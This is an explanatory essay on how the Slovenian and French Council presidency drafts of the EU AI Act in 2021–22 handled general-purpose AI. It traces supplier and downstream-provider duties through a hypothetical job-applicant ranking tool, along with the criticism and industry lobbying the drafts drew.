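# General-purpose AI in the Council's drafts of the EU AI Act, 2021–22: the Slovenian and French presidency texts

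## What the Commission proposed in 2021 and how the Council amends a law

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, then spent about three years amending it before they adopted it in 2024. They found general-purpose AI harder to deal with than most of the rest. The term covers systems that perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, and that people can use in many contexts. The Commission's draft had no article on them. The Council's presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings for six months, proposed changes to the draft. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed an Article 52a, under which such systems would not by themselves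 be subject to the Act. In May 2022 the French presidency replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c, which put duties on the companies that supply them.

### Risk classes and intended purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) was modelled on product safety law. It would ban a few practices outright, including social scoring by public authorities, and allow high-risk systems onto the market only if they met a set of requirements. It would also require disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, and rely on voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

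A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already needed an outside check before sale. Or its use could be listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and essential services such as credit. The employment entry included software for advertising vacancies, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

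Every entry on that list depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation show what that use is. The Commission said explicitly that a system's function alone does not determine its risk class. For example, software sold to sort customer e-mails by content falls outside the high-risk rules, but the same software sold to sort job applications is high-risk.

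The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The Commission wanted one identifiable person to be responsible for each high-risk system, whether or not that person had designed it, and it placed nearly all the obligations on the provider. Before sale, the provider has to run a risk-management process, use data sets that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. It then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets all these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body. It signs a declaration that the system complies, attaches the CE mark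 found on toys and appliances, registers the system in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years.

Most breaches carried a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The ceiling rose to €30 million or 6 per cent for breaches of the data requirement and for forbidden practices. The user, meaning the organisation that deploys the system, had far fewer duties. It had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control and report serious incidents.

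Under Article 28, a distributor, importer, user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it markets the system under its own name, changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market, or makes a "substantial modification" to the system. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose for which the system passed its assessment. In the last two cases, the original provider stops being a provider. These rules apply only to systems that are already high-risk.

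### Systems with no single purpose

Most general-purpose systems of 2021 and 2022 were language models of the same generation as GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had introduced in 2020 and offered to other firms to build on. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a paper from a campaign group that wanted duties for the makers of such models, lists two dozen of them, including BERT, Codex, DALL·E 2 and PaLM. One language model could be used in several hundred products, such as chatbots, advertisement writers, decision aids and spam bots. The makers did not always know what their models could do or what flaws they had. GPT-3 could write simple programs, which its developers had not expected, and researchers found that it was biased against Muslims. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, after both presidency drafts, and newer models have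 long since surpassed everything on the institute's list.

A model of this kind fits badly into a law that starts from a product's intended purpose. The institute illustrates this with image recognition. A system that finds signs of skin cancer has one intended purpose, as does a system that finds potholes in pictures of roads, but a system that does both has two. A language model can have as many purposes as its customers find for it. On one reading, if the maker's documents name none of the uses in Annex III, the model is not high-risk and its maker has almost no obligations. One could also argue that a company selling a model for any text task intends the regulated tasks too, and so has to comply for uses it has never heard of. The Commission's text allows both readings, though the lenient one fits better with a definition that refers to "the specific context and conditions of use".

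The strict reading would also be very hard to apply, because the requirements depend on the system's intended purpose. A provider has to test its system against metrics and thresholds suited to that purpose, and use data that reflect the people and setting the system is intended for. Article 3 even defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose, so a model without one has, strictly speaking, no performance to measure. The accuracy of GPT-3, for example, depends on the task. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) says that intended purpose still "sits awkwardly" with general-purpose AI in the adopted law.

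The Commission knew that companies build on other people's models. Annex IV, on technical documentation, required providers to describe any pre-trained systems they took from third parties and how they used or modified them. Recital 60 added that suppliers of pre-trained models, among others, "should cooperate, as appropriate, with providers and users". But a recital is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret a law and creates no duty by itself, and the Commission wrote no article requiring this cooperation. Its draft treated a pre-trained model as a component that the provider of the finished product had to document. The adopted law, by contrast, names general-purpose AI models even in basic definitions such as "placing on the market", as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows.

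### A recruitment tool under the Commission's text

Suppose a large company licenses a language model to other businesses. The model's documentation describes a general tool for working with text and contains nothing about hiring. A firm with 30 employees licenses the model, adds its own instructions and interface, and sells the result under its own brand as a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer buys and uses the tool.

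The tool is high-risk because the employment entry in Annex III covers ranking applicants. Its provider is the small firm, which developed the system and markets it under its own name. Article 3 is enough to establish this without Article 28. The passage in Annex IV on third-party models supports the same reading, because it only makes sense if a provider can build on somebody else's work. The 30-person firm therefore has all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500.

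The firm can do some of the work well. It can test whether the ranking treats men and women alike, log each ranking and give the recruiter a way to overrule it. But it also has to vouch for the quality of data it has never seen, which the large company used to train the model. Where relevant, it has to document where those data came from and how much computing the training used. An average cost estimate is a poor guide for a firm that first has to get this information from its supplier, and the data requirement carries the higher fine.

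The Commission's relief for small companies does not help the firm much. With 30 staff, the firm probably counts as a "small-scale provider", which brings priority access to regulatory sandboxes (test environments under official supervision) and lower fees for conformity assessment. But the firm does its own assessment, so it pays no such fee.

The large company, meanwhile, has almost no obligations. On the lenient reading, it provides an AI system but not a high-risk one, so it has no legal duty to show the small firm its training data or test results. The firm can get such information only by contract, and a company of 30 people can rarely dictate terms. The Future of Life Institute, repeating an argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, warned that small businesses could find compliance too burdensome or even impossible. Both groups were objecting to the exclusion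 of general-purpose AI from the Act, but their argument also applies to the Commission's text. They had no actual cases to cite because the law did not yet exist.

The employer is the user. It has to follow the instructions, watch for problems, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant.

The result is much less certain if the large company's website says the model is good for shortlisting candidates. Sales material is evidence of intended purpose, so the model itself may then be high-risk, with the large company as its provider. If the small firm then retrains the model heavily enough to count as a substantial modification, Article 28 makes the small firm the provider and releases the large company entirely, even though the large company still has nearly all the useful information about the original training.

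Updates are another problem. Suppliers of online services often replace their models. If a new version affects the ranking tool's compliance, the tool needs a new conformity assessment, and Article 28, read literally, makes whoever made the modification the provider. The large company would then become the provider of a recruitment tool it may not know exists, and the small firm would no longer have a provider's obligations. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this result.

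The gap is widest without the small firm, when an employer licenses the general model directly and uses it to rank applicants. Article 28 covers a change of purpose only if the system was already high-risk, and this one was not. The employer has arguably developed nothing, and it markets nothing. It would be a stretch to say that a customer typing requests into somebody else's product puts a high-risk system into service under its own name. On a literal reading, the system may therefore have no provider.

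### How the Council changes a proposal

Governments noticed early that the roles were unclear, though at first not because of language models. In May 2021, the Dutch foreign minister told the Dutch Senate in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Kaag, 2021) that the definition of provider was unclear, so it was uncertain who had to do the conformity assessment and when. The Dutch government was thinking mainly of public bodies that build systems for their own use.

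An objection like this enters the law slowly. Parliament and Council legislate on an equal footing (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*), and each first works out its own position. In the Council, the work begins in a working party of national officials, in this case the telecommunications working party. The Slovenian presidency described the first months in a progress report of 22 November 2021 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). The working party had met several times under the Portuguese presidency and eight more times since July, largely to hear the Commission present its text and to hold a first discussion. On 5 October the presidency asked the national delegations for written comments on the first 29 articles.

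Delegations comment by filling in a table, such as the one Denmark used in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), with the Commission's text in one column and space for their own wording and remarks beside it. Eighteen member states replied, and the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects 17 of the replies. Belgium pointed out that AI systems can be "repurposed for various uses". It separately asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier has to reduce a risk or answer for damage, and whether the parties could settle this by contract, which might leave the user responsible for everything. The Netherlands wanted clearer roles for organisations that are both provider and user. Neither government mentioned general-purpose AI in these opening remarks, but Belgium's question about responsibility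 is the one the recruitment tool raises. The Council of the European Union's progress report lists the division of responsibilities along the supply chain among the issues still open.

The presidency uses the comments and meetings to write a compromise text, a non-binding redraft of the proposal that it puts to the other member states. Its job is to find wording that enough of the 27 can accept, so the text is not the chairing government's own position, and a Slovenian presidency draft is poor evidence of what the Slovenian government wanted. The cycle can repeat many times. The Czech presidency was on its fourth draft by October 2022, and had drawn on written comments and bilateral contacts with other governments to write it (Council of the European Union, 2022).

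Once a text looks ready, it goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and then to the ministers, who for the AI Act are those responsible for telecommunications. The ministers need a qualified majority, which normally means 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The position they agree on for the Council's talks with Parliament is called the general approach. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, where the presidency speaks for the Council.

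The Council's chair changes every six months, so no single government led the negotiations from start to finish. Portugal was chair when the Commission published its proposal, and Slovenia took over in July 2021. France chaired for the first half of 2022 and Czechia for the second, and the Council adopted its general approach that December. Sweden followed, and then Spain chaired in the second half of 2023 and conducted the last trilogues.

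## The Slovenian text of November 2021: no duties for general-purpose AI as such

The Slovenian presidency presented its first compromise text, document 14278/21 of 29 November 2021, to the working party on 30 November. The text was only a partial redraft, covering Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes. The presidency had run out of time for Articles 8 to 22, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems and many of the provider's duties, and left them nearly as the Commission had written them. But it did add Article 52a, under a new title on "general purpose AI systems". The telecommunications ministers were due to discuss progress on 3 December, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency's work*.

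The presidency counted written comments from 18 member states before it began drafting, but the Council's tables list 19 because a second table adds Hungary and Ireland. Slovakia complained that the 26 October deadline was too short for so many articles, and sent remarks without proposed wording. The presidency did not attribute the idea for Article 52a to any of these governments.

### The definition and the recital

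In Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose, the presidency added that general-purpose AI systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Every entry in Annex III depends on intended purpose, so this addition alone keeps a general model off the high-risk list and rules out the strict reading of the Commission's text.

No article defines a general-purpose system, and only recital 70a, which is not binding, describes one. Its examples of generally applicable functions include speech recognition, translation, video generation and question answering. The description depends on the kind of function rather than the number of uses, so a program that only translates seems to qualify. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act*, found the term confusing. They thought a tool for making deepfakes could fit the recital even though it is not general-purpose. A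 company could have tried to exploit this vagueness, but it would have gained little if it then sold the tool for a use listed in Annex III.

The same draft explicitly included generative AI in its definition of an AI system. A program that writes text was therefore an AI system under the Act, but its supplier could still have no duties if the program was general enough.

Recital 70a ends with a request that suppliers of general-purpose systems "cooperate, as appropriate" with the providers and users who depend on them, and with the authorities. The Commission's recital 60 had contained much the same request to companies that supply pre-trained models. Article 52a contains no such duty, so a supplier that refused to cooperate would not have breached it.

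### The four paragraphs of Article 52a

Under the exemption in paragraph 1, placing a general-purpose system on the market, putting it into service and using it do not "by themselves only" make the system subject to the Act. The presidency left out this qualification in its cover note, telling delegations that none of these steps should trigger any of the requirements.

Some readers also described the article in the broader way. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, wrote that the Council's version excluded all general-purpose systems, then explained that it exempted systems that merely had the potential for risky uses. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) more accurately said that the systems stay outside the Act unless somebody combines them with high-risk applications. The Central European Times reported that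 the rules would apply only to systems that were "trademarked" or part of a regulated system. That report omits the purpose for which the system is sold or used, on which the whole article depends.

The qualification may also matter for the practices the Act bans. As Kazim and colleagues pointed out, the bans, unlike Annex III, do not depend on intended use, so it is unclear how they apply to a system that officially has no intended purpose. A court could reasonably hold that a general model that manipulates people in a forbidden way falls under the ban because of what it does, and not "only" because somebody supplied it. The presidency did not address this.

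Under paragraph 2, the provider is any person who places a general-purpose system on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, or who uses one, for an intended purpose that brings it under the Act. The drafting is clumsy because "for an intended purpose" directly follows a phrase about making the system available, so it could refer to the original supplier's sale. This reading makes little sense, because under Article 3(12) the supplier's general-purpose system has no intended purpose. The presidency presumably meant the purpose of the person who becomes the provider.

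Paragraph 3 applies the same rule to anyone who builds a general-purpose system into a regulated one, "with or without modifying it". According to the recital, this person is the provider of the finished system, not of the model inside it. Under paragraph 4, these rules apply whether or not the general-purpose system is open source. Publishing a model for free creates no duties by itself, but a company that downloads the model to score loan applicants has all the duties of a provider.

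### The recruitment tool under Article 52a

Under the Slovenian text, the 30-person firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on a large company's language model is the provider of that tool. It was the provider under the Commission's text as well, but now it doesn't matter how heavily the firm retrained the model. The large company has no duties, and it no longer has to rely on a lenient reading of the law to show this.

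The article makes a bigger difference where an employer licenses the general model directly and uses it to rank applicants. Under the Commission's text, this system arguably had no provider. The word "uses" in paragraph 2 makes the employer the provider, so somebody is responsible for the ranking. But the employer has to meet all the requirements for a high-risk system before ranking anybody. That is a lot to expect of someone who bought a tool for working with text, and some employers would surely not have realised that the requirements applied to them.

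The position is less clear if the large company's own website recommends the model for shortlisting candidates. In its progress report, the presidency explained that "any operator" who specifies an intended purpose and supplies the system for it should count as the provider, which would include the original supplier. The company's lawyers could reply that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose under Article 3(12), whatever the website says. The presidency's reading is more sensible, but the text of the article does not exclude the other.

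Updates also remain a problem. The presidency did not amend Article 28, so replacing its model could still make the large company the provider of the ranking tool. The company could now argue that paragraph 1 protects it because it has only supplied a general-purpose system. Article 52a does not determine which rule takes priority.

In all these cases, the requirements for recruitment software stay as strict as before. The article affects who has to meet them, which is nearly always the company closest to the job applicant.

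### The case for the exemption

The presidency's stated reason was that a general-purpose system may become part of someone else's product, where the original supplier has little or no influence over compliance. This is partly true of the recruitment tool. The large company cannot decide how long an employer keeps its logs or whether a recruiter may overrule a ranking. But it controls the training data and is the only party that can document them properly.

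Elsewhere in the progress report, the presidency itself treated the allocation of duties as open. It recorded a remark by several member states that providers would carry most of the obligations, and added that it might make sense to reconsider who is responsible for what, because the boundaries between companies in the supply chain are often unclear. It also conceded that the requirement for complete and error-free data, which Article 52a left with the downstream company, looked almost impossible to meet in most cases.

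A stronger argument for the exemption is that nobody can assess a risk properly without knowing the use. Kazim and colleagues, some of whom worked at the AI auditing company Holistic AI, welcomed the exemption for this reason. The result of a bias test on a language model depends on the task. A model may translate court documents fairly but rank nurses unfairly, so a test on one task is weak evidence about the other. A model may also have no customers in any regulated field, and high-risk duties would then cost its supplier money without protecting anyone in the situations the Act lists.

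BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, later made a similar argument against another Council draft, writing that broad regulation of these systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The US government also asked for a broader exemption, in an unofficial paper of October 2022. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* traces many of the paper's ideas to comments the US had sent in March.

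The argument about use does not cover faults in the model itself, such as poor security and badly documented data, which exist whatever a customer does with it. Kazim and colleagues conceded that general-purpose systems might be the right place to regulate, since so many other systems derive from them. They wanted somebody to monitor these systems throughout their lives, even if the main requirements did not apply. Malgieri and Tiani expected more clarity and fewer burdens for developers, but also feared gaps in protection and weaker duties at the design stage.

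### The objections and an alternative

Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, examined Article 52a in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) reproduces the passage. Edwards was pleased that paragraph 2 applies to companies that put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use without substantially modifying it. But she objected that such a company "almost certainly lacks mandatory access" to the training and testing data and cannot compel the supplier to change anything. A contract could give it these rights, but she thought that highly unlikely, especially with several companies in the supply chain. Paragraph 1 exempted suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which control the models and have the resources to test and modify them.

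Edwards was right about access. The new provisions deal with it only through the request for cooperation in recital 70a, which a small firm could not enforce. Her statement that the article removes the supplier's liability needs some qualification. On the lenient reading of the Commission's text, the supplier had no high-risk duties to lose. Article 52a also concerns duties under the AI Act, not compensation for damage. Malgieri and Tiani noted that the Commission was holding a separate consultation on compensation.

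ALLAI, whose paper the Future of Life Institute summarises, was more concerned with the economic effects. It warned that small European firms could lose access to the best models if they had to make those models compliant themselves, which would put Europe at a disadvantage to the United States and China. Even if the supplier helped, its customers would be fully responsible for any damage, with no adequate way to seek redress. They might then avoid such models, and innovation would become more concentrated among the developers.

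The concern about access is plausible for a firm with 30 employees. But duties for suppliers could also limit access, if an American company decided that selling in Europe was not worth the effort of complying. Under Article 52a, a customer could still have sued its supplier for breach of contract, though this would probably not have helped much if the supplier had written the contract.

In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute published draft articles that would have put duties on the original suppliers of general-purpose systems. A supplier would have to comply fully with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, give its customers safety information and register the system in the EU database. Before sale, a notified body (an outside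 organisation officially authorised to carry out conformity assessments) would examine the supplier's quality management and technical documentation. A company that adapted the system for a regulated use would also become a provider, but the original developer would keep its own duties. According to the institute, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of this approach to including general-purpose systems.

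The institute argued that a flaw in a popular model can affect every product built on it, so assessing the model once would spare hundreds of customers some of the work. This argument is convincing for security and training data quality, but less so for accuracy, which Article 15 ties to a system's intended purpose. The institute went too far when it wrote that an outside assessment would "guarantee" accurate systems.

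Oddly, the proposal would also have required the supplier of a general model to get an outside assessment even if nobody used the model for recruitment or anything else in Annex III, while the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product. The draft articles contained no exception for open source, although the institute's list of models includes GPT-NeoX-20B, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI had released for free.

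A smaller change would have met much of Edwards's objection. The presidency could have moved the sentence on cooperation from the recital into Article 52a, made it binding and listed the documents a supplier had to hand over. The small firm would still have been the provider, but it would have had a legal right to the information it needed, and nobody would have had to certify a model for every conceivable use.

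### The governments' comments

A Council of the European Union document of 11 February 2022 lists 21 member states that had commented on Articles 30 to 85 of the Slovenian text, a range that includes Article 52a. One was Slovenia, which no longer held the presidency. The list does not show which governments commented on general-purpose AI or what they wanted. According to the Future of Life Institute, many member states commented on Article 52a.

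Estonia's comments of April 2022, which the Council of the European Union circulated, show why the list is poor evidence of anyone's position. The French presidency had kept Article 52a unchanged in its early drafts, and Estonia left the space beside all four paragraphs blank. It did comment on neighbouring articles, where it wanted users who publish AI-generated content, including text, to disclose this, and found the rules for regulatory sandboxes too prescriptive. Estonia may have been content with Article 52a, or it may not yet have had a view on it.

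The Future of Life Institute reported that by May 2022 the French presidency was reviewing the comments and considering moving Article 52a to the front of the Act as Article 4a. That month the presidency marked Article 52a as deleted and created an Article 4a, but the new article imposed duties on suppliers.

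## The French text of May 2022: duties for suppliers, with exceptions

The French presidency sent its replacement for Article 52a to the other member states on 13 May 2022, as document 9029/22. This compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), consists of a definition, three new articles and an exemption for smaller companies. It shows Article 52a only as deleted text. The telecommunications working party discussed the new articles four days later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

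### The definition and Article 4a

The Slovenian presidency had described general-purpose AI only in a recital, but Article 3(1b) of the French text gives a binding definition. It covers any AI system that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering or translation. The definition adds that the system "may be used in a plurality of contexts", but this reads more like a description than a condition, so a program that only translates seems to qualify. The definition includes open-source systems, and the presidency made no exception for them.

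Under Article 4a(1), general-purpose systems have to comply only with the Act's bans, its disclosure rules and Article 4b. This removes the earlier doubt about whether the bans apply to a system with no intended purpose. But the word "only" creates a new problem. If a supplier advertises its general model for shortlisting job candidates, one would expect the full high-risk rules to apply. The supplier could reply that the model is still a general-purpose system, so only the shorter list of duties in Article 4b applies.

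Article 4a(2) extends the duties to pre-trained models, even if the user will fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties by calling its model an unfinished component.

### What Article 4b requires

Article 4b applies to general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. This condition is very easy to meet, because almost any language model could rank job applicants, whether or not its supplier intends it to. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) accurately described the result as a subset of the Act's obligations for a wide range of systems.

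The presidency also had to adapt the high-risk requirements, which depend on a system's intended purpose. Paragraph 6 replaces the intended purpose with the system's possible high-risk uses. This gives suppliers something to test against, but they have to consider all eight areas in Annex III, along with regulated products such as medical devices.

The requirements themselves had changed since the Commission's proposal. The presidency's versions are in its consolidated draft of the whole Act, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) of 15 June, which has the same title as the May document. Article 4b applies five of them, some only in part:

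- Article 9, risk management. The supplier runs a continuous process to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the system.
- Article 10, data. The supplier examines its training, validation and testing data for bias and gaps. The data have to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.
- Article 11, technical documentation. The supplier writes it before sale and keeps it up to date.
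- Article 13, instructions for use. Customers learn who the provider is, what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it is, and what computing resources and maintenance it needs.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes protection against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail.

Article 9 is less demanding than it looks because the presidency limited it to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the provider of a language model would have to deal with biased training data, but not with an employer that gives its recruiters too little time to check the model's rankings of applicants.

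Article 4b leaves out Article 12, on automatic logging, and Article 14, on human oversight. It also leaves out the quality management system, the duty to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and the duty to report serious incidents. The last omission is odd, because Article 61 still requires the supplier to monitor its system after sale. The May draft required a supplier to describe human oversight measures in its instructions. The presidency dropped this requirement in the June draft, which made sense because the supplier didn't have to build any such measures.

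Lilian Edwards, who had criticised the Slovenian text, saw a gap here. She told Williams, in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, a mid-2022 New Statesman article, that human oversight would be an extremely tough duty for suppliers, but that their customers couldn't do much about it alone either. Her point is partly true of the recruitment tool. The small firm can easily let a recruiter overrule a ranking, but explaining why the model ranked one applicant above another is much harder without the supplier's help.

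The supplier also takes on several of a provider's formal duties. Under the Council's version of Article 16, it puts its name and address on the system (point aa, which was not in the Commission's proposal), has the system assessed before sale (e), registers it (f), corrects or withdraws it if it does not comply (g), attaches the CE mark (i) and proves compliance to an authority on request (j). It signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the technical documentation available for ten years. Many of the big suppliers are American, and a company outside the EU may need a representative inside it.

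The supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. It skips the usual first step, checking the quality management system. It checks its documentation against the requirements, then checks that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. No outside body takes part, even if the model could end up in a medical device that itself needs an outside check.

Finally, paragraph 5 requires suppliers to cooperate with downstream providers and give them "the necessary information" to comply. In the Slovenian text, this was only a request in a recital. But the cooperation must preserve trade secrets and confidential business information "as appropriate". Edwards told Williams that this qualification "could pretty much render this duty non-existent". That may be too pessimistic, since a supplier can often share test results without revealing how it built the model. However,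 nobody is responsible under the text for deciding what is appropriate, and a firm with 30 employees is unlikely to take a large supplier to court over it.

### The two exemptions

Under Article 4c, none of Article 4b applies if the supplier has explicitly excluded "any high-risk uses" in its instructions or accompanying information. The supplier must do so in good faith, and the exclusion is not justified if the supplier has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If the supplier later learns of "statistically significant trends of market misuse", it must take all necessary measures to stop them.

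The scope of this exemption is unclear. If the condition about misuse is read literally, very few suppliers could qualify, because any competent supplier knows that some customers ignore instructions. A more generous reading is that a sentence in the terms of use is enough until misuse becomes common. The presidency did not say how much misuse makes a significant trend, or how a company that publishes its model for download would measure it.

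Article 55a(3) exempts micro, small and medium-sized companies from Article 4b altogether. Under the EU's usual definition, these are companies with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The staff of a parent company count too, so a small laboratory inside a large group would not qualify.

This exemption is much more generous than the one for companies that sell high-risk systems, which covers only microenterprises and only the quality management system. A supplier's size also has little to do with the risk, since hundreds of companies can build on a model from a firm of 100 people.

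Both exemptions also remove the duty to share information. However, under Article 67 of the June draft, a market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) could still order an exempt supplier to change or withdraw a general-purpose system that complied with the Act but presented a risk.

### The recruitment tool under the French text

The 30-person firm that built its tool for ranking job applicants on a large company's language model is still the tool's provider, with all of a provider's duties. But the large company now has duties too, even if its documentation never mentions hiring. It has to consider the risks of ranking applicants, examine its training data for bias, state how accurate the model is and assess its own compliance. It also has to give the small firm the information the firm needs. The firm can then document data it has never seen, which it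 could not reliably do under either earlier text.

The large company might prefer to write "not for any high-risk use" in its terms. If it does so in good faith, it has none of these duties, and the small firm would break those terms by building the tool. The firm would have to find another supplier or give up the product. If the company keeps selling to firms that it knows are ranking applicants, it is not acting in good faith, and the exemption fails.

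If the model instead comes from a company with 40 employees, that supplier is exempt because of its size. The 30-person firm then has the same duties as before but no legal right to any information, which leaves it no better off than under Article 52a. The risk to job applicants is the same in both cases, and the presidency's relief for one small company disadvantages another. The exemption may not help the supplier much either, because a careful customer would have good reason to buy from a large company whose model comes with documentation and a CE mark.

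The presidency had deleted Article 52a, but an employer that licenses the general model directly and uses it to rank applicants is still responsible. Under Article 23a of the June draft, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a new high-risk system.

### Why the text changed

The presidency explained briefly that it wanted a better balance between the suppliers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems built on them. The French presidency's progress report of 16 May 2022 gives the same reason, a "fair distribution of responsibilities" along the supply chain. These explanations are good evidence of what the new articles were meant to achieve, but weaker evidence of why they appeared in May, since the same presidency had kept Article 52a in its earlier drafts.

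Williams wrote that a backlash against the Slovenian text had "prompted a major U-turn". Critics did object to that text, and the French text moved in the direction they wanted. But Williams does not identify anyone in the Council who changed their mind because of the criticism. "U-turn" is also a little misleading, because the two texts came from different presidencies.

The most direct evidence suggests that the other governments prompted the change. The progress report records that most delegations sent written comments on Articles 30 to 85 at the end of January 2022, and the Future of Life Institute reported that the presidency was reviewing comments on Article 52a in particular. A presidency needs a majority for its text, so these comments probably mattered more than articles and legal opinions, although some governments may well have taken their arguments from the critics. It is unclear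 which governments asked for the change, or how many.

The progress report also lists the issues that remained open, including the definition of AI, the governance structure and the rules for the police, but not general-purpose AI. The report is dated the day before the working party discussed the new articles, so the omission does not mean that the governments had accepted them. It shows only that the presidency did not expect to single the subject out. The subject was still unsettled in the following months.

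The first reactions outside the Council were mixed. Edwards called the text a big improvement. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the Act through Parliament, also welcomed it, but objected to the shortened list of requirements, the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller companies. He wanted general-purpose systems to meet every requirement in the Act.

### The suppliers' objections

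Industry thought the text went much too far. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, told Williams that most customers would not use these systems for anything high-risk, and asked whether they should all have to go through the requirements. She also said the Commission had underestimated compliance costs by assuming average IT salaries instead of the higher pay of compliance officers, and mentioned estimates of €100,000 to €300,000 per AI system. Her association had an obvious interest in a high figure, but the Commission had not costed a model with hundreds of possible uses.

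On 27 September 2022, ten trade associations asked the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI, in a joint statement led by BSA, which represents software companies (BSA, 2022). They argued that the proposals would abandon the principle that duties depend on a system's risk. They also said that suppliers of harmless systems would face "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations", that open-source developers would suffer badly, and that European companies would adopt AI more slowly.

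The first of these objections is the strongest, because the Act was supposed to regulate uses and Article 4b applies to a model that nobody has yet used for anything risky. The complaint about open source also has some merit, since a developer that gives a model away earns nothing from it to pay for compliance. But the exemption for smaller companies would have covered many such developers, and the others could have tried to exclude high-risk uses. The word "retroactive" is harder to justify, at least for new models, because the duties apply before sale.

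Google and Microsoft also wanted the main burden to fall on the companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. Williams reported that Google had proposed a separate legal category of "deployers" for these companies and was willing to give them information to help them show compliance. That is close to what Article 4b(5) requires, so Google disagreed with the French text mainly over the other paragraphs. Microsoft had strongly supported the Commission's original approach. It had invested more than $1 billion in OpenAI and sold access to GPT-3 through its cloud service.

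OpenAI made its case in private. In June 2022, three of its employees told Commission officials that they were worried about general-purpose systems being classed as high-risk, according to Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper for Commission and Council officials, which TIME obtained through freedom of information requests and published in full.

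In this paper, OpenAI comments on the presidency's June draft, arguing that GPT-3 is not high-risk "by itself" and that the company already qualified for the Article 4c exemption because it restricted risky uses. For instance, OpenAI would not have supported a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might have supported one who used it to draft job advertisements. The recruitment tool would therefore probably have been against OpenAI's rules.

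OpenAI's main complaint was about the condition on misuse. A supplier that looks for misuse will find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption, which it could have kept by not looking. OpenAI warned that this would encourage companies "to turn a blind eye to potential risks". This is a good argument, and the presidency's wording was badly designed. OpenAI proposed deleting the condition and instead exempting suppliers that exclude high-risk uses, periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

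That would have fixed the incentive but also made the exemption much safer for OpenAI. A supplier could have met all three conditions without documenting its training data for the authorities or telling downstream firms anything. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

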